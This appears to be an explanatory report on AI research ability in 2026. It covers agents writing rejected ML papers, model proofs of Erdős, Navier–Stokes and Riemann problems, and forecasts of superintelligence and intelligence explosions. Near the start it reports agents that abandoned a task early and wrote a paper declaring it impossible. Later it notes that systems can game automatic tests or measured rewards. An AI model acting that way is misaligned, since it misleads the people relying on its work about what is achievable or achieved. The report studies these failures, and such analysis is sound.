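They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

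The agents completed all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers said they had started with similar approaches themselves. But the agents responded poorly when the first results were disappointing. In the data-table project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done.

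The agents also planned their time badly. The one studying personas had set aside about 42 hours for exploring ideas but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated the data-table project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent instead spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left for testing its best one properly. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

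Two cases are little evidence of how often agents would fail. A system that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on two in a row 25% of the time. Both questions came from strong papers, so agents might do better on more routine research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, and the original authors had taken much longer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

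The two cases are more informative about where the agents failed. The engineering worked and the first ideas were sound, so the weak point was deciding what to do with bad results. A shortage of money or time is unlikely to be the cause, since the agents had both left. The software bug is also a weaker explanation, because it reset one run 14 times and the other five times, but the two papers failed in the same way.

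It's harder to tell whether the agents lacked judgement or didn't use it. A copy of the same model reviewed the drafts without seeing how the agent had written them. It never recommended acceptance and made many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers, including that the agent had hand-picked convenient examples. So the model could recognise the main faults. But it listed them among many minor ones, and the agent added caveats in response instead of changing its approach. The reviewer may also have been less perceptive than it seems, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right to reject them too.

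Kirgis and colleagues tried to draw the skill out by telling the agents to explore for longer, increasing the amount of reasoning and having another model improve the software. More reasoning improved the writing and the literature review, but the main failures remained. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the skill is missing, but not by much if the attempts are similar. The researchers' explanations for the failures range from a lack of creativity to sticking to an early conclusion.

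An experiment could test an agent's judgement separately from its ability to carry out the work. A researcher would step in only when the agent had to choose a direction, telling it to start again or use real data, but not how. If the resulting papers were much better, judgement would be what the agent lacked in practice. In the reverse experiment, the agent would choose the direction and people would do the rest. Neither experiment would provide a label for training, but together they would isolate judgement better than a single verdict on a finished paper does.

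## New results in mathematics and science from frontier models

Mathematics, unlike research judgement, has a reliable way to check answers. It also has thousands of open problems. If nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains the solution, so a model that solves it can't simply be recalling the answer.

It can be hard to know whether a problem is still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of the papers that solved them. GPT-5 had found those papers, which is useful but doesn't show that it can go beyond its training data.

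The main results of 2026 are more reliable, partly because of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about, so people still have to.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 5, 12} isn't, because 3 divides 12. Each number *a* in a primitive set contributes 1/(*a* log *a*) to a sum, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that any excess of this sum over 1 shrinks to zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman had proved a weaker version, with about 1.399 in place of 1.

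In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open Erdős problem and no other information, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

The proof uses a random walk that starts at a very large number. At each step, the walk divides the current number *n* by one of the prime powers that divide it, and each power of a prime *p* has probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability log 2 / log 12, or 28%, to 3 with the same probability (dividing by 4), and to 4 with probability log 3 / log 12, or 44%. The probabilities add up to 100% because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

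Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk visits at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If we choose the starting number at random in the right way, the chance of visiting a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). The total in the conjecture is therefore at most slightly more than 1.

The parts of this argument are standard. Mathematicians call such a walk a Markov chain, and number theorists have used these logarithmic weights, named after Hans von Mangoldt, since the nineteenth century. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, by Price, Lichtman, Terence Tao and other mathematicians, says that earlier papers had not explicitly used Markov chains for this purpose. In retrospect, many of their arguments involved a different chain. Tao thought the proof revealed a connection between two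 fields that had not been described before. He also told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that the people who had tried the problem had all started in a slightly wrong direction, and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

The proof has since passed a check in Lean, and the mathematicians used its method to prove a second conjecture from 1966. The proof is strong evidence against the familiar-combinations reading, in which a model can combine skills only in ways its training data already combine them. Lichtman knew the literature well enough to hold the previous record and had not found this combination there. The proof fits the new-combinations reading, because every part of it was already in textbooks.

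### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

We can't infer from Price's success how often models fail, because nobody counts the people who tried other problems and got nothing. Companies don't publish their failures either. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that when OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also failed to solve other major problems, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many.

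In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) dealt with this by choosing the problems first. Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 open problems on his website, and these became 68 conjectures in Lean. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt counted only if it produced a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or false.

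A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at these five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
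| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The requirement for a Lean proof probably lowered the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the English version could cite.

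Erdős posed Problem 1, the oldest of the five, in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and its largest number is half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved the conjecture false by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like if the set is large enough.

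Astra's proof uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices, then constructs the sets from them. Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski don't yet say how much of it is new. They expect solutions to problems like these to contain important new ideas, but they warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. They add that experts need time to tell the difference.

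Astra probably didn't recall the solutions, since nobody knew of any before August 2026. We can't rule out that OpenAI had used some of these problems in reinforcement learning, because 50 of the 68 Lean statements come from a public collection. But without known solutions to imitate, Astra would still have had to find them through its own attempts. The six disproofs of problem 74 also seem to use three distinct arguments, which we wouldn't expect from a model that had memorised one.

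The low score was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, by The Next Web's count. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors. A list of solutions doesn't show how many problems the model tried.

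### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof on 8 September 2026 that it can.

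Some 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million. OpenAI had also run its model on the other open Millennium problems and a few more. The runs used 300 billion tokens in all, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

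The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally accept the result. But Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team showed in October that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in OpenAI's 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem and that the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

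It is less clear how much the model's proof depended on human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, and they had used OpenAI's chatbot in their work. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admitted, though he called the evidence circumstantial. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If Buckmaster is right, the model still had to complete a proof that he and Alpöge had not published, but it might have started with the most important idea. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's records.

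Two months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and which ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, first stated in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, which experts had vetted long before, and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

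The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Other recent claims are less certain. OpenAI says it has proved part of a third Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but has kept the 1,147-page proof private. Alpöge and Buckmaster have announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times described it in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

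The Riemann proof was joint work between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. In a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came from combining several existing techniques, and Claude proposed important ideas for doing so.

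### New combinations or new ideas

If that description is right, even the most famous result of the year fits the view that AI systems get new results by combining existing ideas in new ways. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Claude seems to have found a new connection.

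No person understands the whole proof, so we can't be sure yet whether it introduces any new ideas. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof's seventeen million lines could easily contain a concept that would deserve its own name if a person had written it. A rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, may help mathematicians decide. If it is correct and uses similar methods, the necessary parts were probably all in the literature. We will learn less from the comparison if its methods are quite different.

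The new-combinations reading is empty if the parts are Lean's axioms and rules of inference, because every Lean proof combines those, just as every Go game combines legal moves. Counting whole techniques instead requires deciding when a changed technique becomes a new one. For problem 1196, Markov chains were old, but this way of applying them to primitive sets was new and solved other problems too. A mathematician who had introduced it would get credit for a new method. The practical question is therefore how far new combinations can take a system. In mathematics, they have taken systems beyond what any person had published, which also rules out the human ceiling for this subject.

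### Biology and neuroscience

Claims of discovery are harder to assess in experimental science. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

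If Claude had those findings when it produced its result, the result is poor evidence that it can go beyond its data, though it may have added something of its own. Records of what the group shared, and when, would help settle this. Such doubts are easier to check when a model solves an open problem in mathematics, because experts can usually search the literature for an earlier proof. Outsiders can't search for an unpublished laboratory finding, so they can't tell whether a model worked it out or read it in a conversation.

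*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) uses papers from before and after each model's training cutoff to try to separate knowledge from reasoning. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game in which the model is given a paper's research question, proposes a subtopic, designs a study and receives the paper's results. The model can then explore another subtopic, repeat the study or draw conclusions, which another model scores against the paper's.

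The best model, GPT-5, scored only 0.295 out of 1. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, and Cui takes this as a sign that much of the models' apparent skill depends on familiar knowledge. But the newer papers may have been harder. They may also have relied on other recent findings missing from the model's training data, in which case the model lacked facts rather than the ability to reason.

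Cui lists DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as July 2024 and o3's as June 2024, so almost the same papers were new to both, but only o3's score fell on them. If the new papers were harder, or if every language model failed on unfamiliar science, DeepSeek-R1 should have done worse too. With so few papers, the difference may just be chance, and Cui acknowledges both the small sample and the uncertain cutoff dates.

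The scoring also favours a model that proposes the same studies as the original researchers. If the model proposes a study that doesn't resemble one from the paper, the game rejects it and gives a hint, even if the study is good. A model that remembers the paper therefore has an advantage, and a model with better ideas than the researchers could lose points.

The newest model in Cui's comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. The mathematical results suggest that it might have, but they come from a subject in which a model can test its ideas without a laboratory. A better version of the test would give each model a summary of the recent background and compare two models on papers published after one model's training cutoff but before the other's.

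### Why abilities are so uneven

Frontier models can now help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But in July 2026, reviewers rejected both papers that Claude agents wrote on open questions in machine learning. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

One explanation is that the training data contain a great deal of mathematics and code but few records of how scientists decide to abandon a project. The other is that developers can do more reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers are easier to check. Both explanations predict strength in mathematics, so we need cases where their predictions differ to distinguish them.

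Lean itself is one. Understanding AI thinks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are probably more Lean than people have ever written. If human examples set the limit, models should be weak in such a rare language, as they were in Brainfuck when they had to write it without running their code. But Lean tells a model at once whether each attempt works, so models can practise on as many problems as their developers can pay for. (Developers may also have trained their models on large amounts of machine-written Lean, but checked machine-written examples are exactly what the second explanation says makes the difference.)

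Several mathematicians who looked at OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper told NPR that it was virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. If data were all that mattered, models should explain their proofs well, because the training data contain huge numbers of clearly written mathematics papers. But no program can check a proof's clarity the way Lean can check its correctness. Haste may also account for some of the problem, since Buckmaster says that he had to rush out his preliminary results too and that they aren't well written either.

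These cases suggest that AI abilities depend more on whether answers can be checked than on training data, though data still matters. Astra needed extensive mathematical knowledge before it could propose anything worth checking. Checking isn't enough for the hardest problems either, as Astra's 172 failed attempts show. The Erdős problems also test only whether a model can answer a question that someone else has asked. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, and a proof checker doesn't help with that.

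## What the evidence implies for forecasts of superintelligence

The argument that a shortage of data will keep AI from reaching superintelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's abilities follow its training data.
2. The data that people produce end at human level.
3. No other source of data is large enough to take a model further.
4. So today's methods won't reach superintelligence.

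### Testing the premises

Models' abilities broadly depend on their training data. Models do worse on what is rare in their data, and developers can raise a score by adding practice material. But this dependence doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a model could still surpass everyone by combining skills from its data in new ways. It would be ruled out only if models could manage nothing but familiar combinations, and the proof of Erdős problem 1196 is strong evidence against that.

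The claim that human data contain only human-level ability is roughly true of a single demonstration, since nobody can record an expert doing what no expert can do. It is less true of a large collection, because learners have surpassed their teachers by averaging out mistakes and combining what different people know.

Abilities that depend on training data need not stop where human data end, because a system can generate its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did. The conclusion that they will stop there therefore depends on the premise that no other source of data is large enough.

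Go and formal mathematics are counterexamples to that premise, since a computer can generate and check as many attempts as its owner can pay for. It is unknown whether the premise holds for other kinds of work. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Money may not be enough, though. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told the site that human expertise is the main constraint. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and the supply of them is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

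Even if no other source of data turned up, the conclusion would hold only if future systems needed as much data as today's. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less driving data than self-driving cars have needed. A system that learned as efficiently could become much more capable with existing data.

### A trend measured on software

These objections don't refute the more modest argument that AI will surpass people wherever a computer can check the answers but improve slowly elsewhere. If that is right, forecasters can't extend a trend from tasks with plenty of data and quick checks to all tasks.

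The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

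METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months. In May 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Most of these tasks involve software, and programs can score them automatically. METR looked at other fields in 2025 and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly.

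A forecast depends heavily on whether other skills are improving as fast as software or more slowly. Suppose the horizon for some other skill is 50 times shorter than for software, a gap of about 5.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the other skill will stay just under two years behind. If the other skill's horizon doubles only once a year, it will take more than five years to reach software's present level, and software will be far ahead by then.

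Nobody knows which case applies to research judgement or business strategy, because measuring a time horizon requires tasks that someone can score. The trend on software is therefore poor evidence of whether these skills will improve quickly or slowly.

### Three kinds of data shortage

AI research may be an important exception to this division between fast and slow subjects. It involves a lot of programming, and its results are often measurable, so AI systems might surpass people at it relatively early. They could then look for ways to learn the remaining skills from much less data.

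*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this would work. It divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems become as good as people at AI research. The second is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with roughly constant computing power. In the third, they learn the other jobs in the economy.

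The essay also distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means developers need more examples like those they have, such as coding exercises of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means they need examples that show the same skills at a higher level. A shortage of coverage means the data lacks whole skills, such as operating factory machines.

Forethought thinks that data might cause a significant delay in the first phase. Limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining. The data also covers skills unevenly, with plenty of code but few examples of good research judgement. If skills from reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work. So even Forethought, which expects an intelligence explosion, accepts much of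 the modest argument up to the point where AI matches human researchers.

Forethought expects no serious shortage in the quantity of data during an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of such an explosion assume that researchers will keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data to test new training methods.

### The paradigm tax

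Gaps in training data could slow the explosion, though, because AI systems would start to invent techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models learned how transformers work from the original 2017 paper and from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI system invents something as important as the transformer, no such material will exist for it. The system might then fall behind human researchers on its own inventions, even if it matches them on older techniques. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

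An AI system that invents something could write it up and add the paper to the next model's training data. Forethought replies that a few papers wouldn't help much, because models need many varied examples to master a concept. It estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A system could write many examples itself, but this takes computing power, and models often learn less well from machine-written data than from human data.

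AI systems scored low in Gleam and MoonBit, two very new programming languages, and an AI researcher may be similarly handicapped when little has been written about a new technique. But coding agents did well in rare languages once they could run and revise their programs. An AI researcher that can test a new technique might likewise need much less text about it, so the handicap may be smaller than the shortage of text suggests.

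### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought also expects data quality to become harder to improve once AI exceeds the best people. Developers now improve it mainly by collecting skills that already exist. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build exercises in which a model must recreate software that people wrote. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

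None of this produces data much better than the best human work (the essay's "human-quality ceiling"). To exceed that ceiling, AI systems have to make better examples themselves. They could spend a long time on each demonstration, then train a new model to reach the same result quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. They could also set problems that no person can solve, as long as the answers are easier to check than to find.

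Forethought therefore expects the ceiling to slow progress without stopping it. The effect may be small, because in many areas companies already use data close to the best human work, and progress there may not have slowed. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

### A handicap that stays the same and one that grows

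Forethought argues that data shortages would slow each step of progress, but that each step could still be faster than the one before. Suppose that, with no shortage of data, three equal steps of progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If shortages make every step take 50% longer, the steps take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each step still takes half as long as the one before, and the total rises from 21 months to 31.5.

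This depends on the handicap staying the same. If it doubles at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate.

| Handicap at each step | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.5, 3, 6 | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

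In this example, progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than a factor of two per step, but growth below that rate still slows progress considerably. If the pattern continued forever, all the steps together would take 24 months with no handicap, 36 months with a constant handicap, and 72 months with one that grows by 50% per step.

The essay predicts a constant handicap because, once AI is above the human-quality ceiling, no later step can draw on better human data, so all those steps lose the same advantage. The paradigm tax also has a limit, because human text can at worst become useless. It might grow for a while as new techniques replace the ones people wrote about, and then stop growing.

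The case that checking would take longer and longer is stronger. A developer can test a small coding skill in minutes, but might need months to find out whether a model has become better at running a research programme. If each step of progress involves skills whose results take longer to appear, checking will slow progress more at each step. Forethought is right that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but it can still take a long time.

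The halving of the step times is also an assumption. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Forethought itself says a lack of computing power could stop the acceleration, because some improvements to training methods may work well only with more computing power, and an explosion in software alone leaves the amount roughly unchanged.

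### Trained networks and learning algorithms

AI systems that became superhuman at AI research might still be poor at medicine or management. Forethought answers that people confuse how well a trained network generalises with how well its learning algorithm does. A trained network often generalises badly. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go. But the learning algorithm can generalise very well, as AlphaZero's did when it learned both games. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, yet people can learn string theory.

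On this view, the AI researchers need to invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, then give it data about medicine. They don't need to know medicine themselves. They could develop the algorithm on mathematics and programming, then test it on accounting software and computer games. If it learned those well too, it would probably also work on tasks outside the computer.

The distinction is sound, and it shows why a model's narrow skills don't imply that AI progress must stay narrow. The examples are less convincing about how much data a new algorithm would need. AlphaZero played millions of games to learn Go, and transformers need large collections of images to learn about images. Both algorithms transferred to a new subject, but neither learned it from a few examples. People are the only known general learners that can do that, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years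 in real environments to develop the ability.

In a related objection, a reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that AI systems might need to learn about as efficiently as people before an explosion could start, whereas the essay predicts that they will achieve this during the explosion. The reader's reason was that a researcher has to learn quickly from few results to stay good at choosing experiments while the field changes. Forethought replied that AI systems could match human researchers without this ability, through greater numbers, speed and knowledge.

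The new algorithm would still need data about each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such data with a developer who also sells to their competitors, but Forethought expects many to agree in exchange for exclusive use of the resulting system. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

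Recording a thousand managers for four months can show how they run their meetings, but recording more people for the same four months would not show how a decision turns out five years later. For jobs that involve such decisions, AI systems would have to learn from records of old decisions, which are often incomplete.

### One environment at a time

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects much slower progress outside AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that AI systems confined to a data centre would improve more on their own tests than at the work those tests are meant to measure.

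Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the data for practice mostly don't exist. The internet is full of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for other jobs it mainly has descriptions and advice. He compares learning a job from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help much, because it would have almost nothing to learn from.

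As evidence, he describes how companies currently add skills to models. According to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, a single engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure in a model. If skills still have to be added this way, AI would reach superintelligence gradually, as engineers built one environment after another.

The time this takes depends heavily on who builds the environments. Suppose the economy's jobs require a million of them. At a week each, 1,000 engineers would need more than 19 years, while 1,000 AI systems working a hundred times as fast would need ten weeks. Reed objects that the AI systems couldn't tell whether their environments were any good. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs. If tests are that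 misleading for software, they are probably worse for work that AI developers understand less well.

Reed also doubts that simulation can replace contact with the real world. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers will choose, and some of those preferences don't exist until the customers see the product. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is usually useless within minutes of starting because the other players don't do what he expected.

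This is a good argument that a simulation can't supply everything, but a weaker one that superintelligence needs practice at every job. A person who moves to a new industry also lacks data about it, but often becomes competent within a year. Reed replies that nobody can develop an algorithm for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies have many such problems, because millions of people already use their models for work. The evidence on transfer is also more mixed than "one environment at a time" suggests, since training on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks with clear answers.

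Reed expects superintelligence to come through the slow spread of AI into the economy, with companies that hold useful data gaining more power than they now realise. Transformer, which interviewed him and Tom Davidson of Forethought, concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. One side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the other thinks this might take five years, 20 years or longer.

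### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also believe that human data are running out as a source of progress. But in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect AI systems to get past this limit by acting in the world and learning from what happens. They predict that such experience will eventually provide far more data than humans do.

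Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more through its own attempts. They want to extend this approach to tasks without a proof checker by using rewards measured in the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. These rewards would depend on what actually happened rather than on an expert's prediction, like judging a cake by eating it rather than by reading the recipe.

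Silver and Sutton thus agree with Reed that models need contact with the real world, but are more hopeful about what it can supply. What it can supply depends largely on the task. If a million people each report once every three months whether a health plan worked, an AI system receives four million results a year. A system that advises large companies on strategy might see only a few dozen results in the same time, and could rarely tell whether its advice had caused them. Adding users can increase the number of results, but doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome that takes five years.

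Measured results can mislead too. A system that learns to maximise hours of sleep might recommend sedatives. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct a system's goals as it learns, which would help with errors that users notice.

### Four routes to superintelligence

The routes considered so far may also combine. In the Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes four ways to reach superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Developers could keep scaling up models and data, find fundamentally new methods, coordinate large numbers of AI agents, or let AI improve itself.

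A shortage of good data is mainly a problem for scaling, according to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026). Self-improvement can create new data, as it did for AlphaZero, and coordination depends on the number of agents. The summary reports an estimate that a task which now takes $1 billion of computing might cost $1,000 in ten years, a millionfold reduction, or about fourfold each year. This roughly matches the trends in the essay, in which computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and training methods become three to six times as efficient.

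Cheaper agents would make much routine intellectual work cheap, but Genewein doesn't claim that numbers and speed alone would guarantee superintelligence. If all the agents share a blind spot, adding more of them won't correct it. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian report on the essay, says that self-improvement can stall if the methods for evaluating progress are unreliable, and that the essay leaves open whether AI will invent new concepts or only recombine old ones.

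One reason to expect progress even if one route stalls is that developers would shift their work to others. HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘* reports that Genewein expects economic and political competition to push them to do so. Having several routes makes superintelligence more likely than any one route would suggest, but the increase is smaller if the routes fail for the same reason. Unreliable evaluation is one such reason, because developers need reliable evaluation to judge a new method, to tell whether a group of agents has done good work, and to let a system improve itself.

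### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on self-improvement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team examined Anthropic's internal data over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

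The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without using AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

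The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

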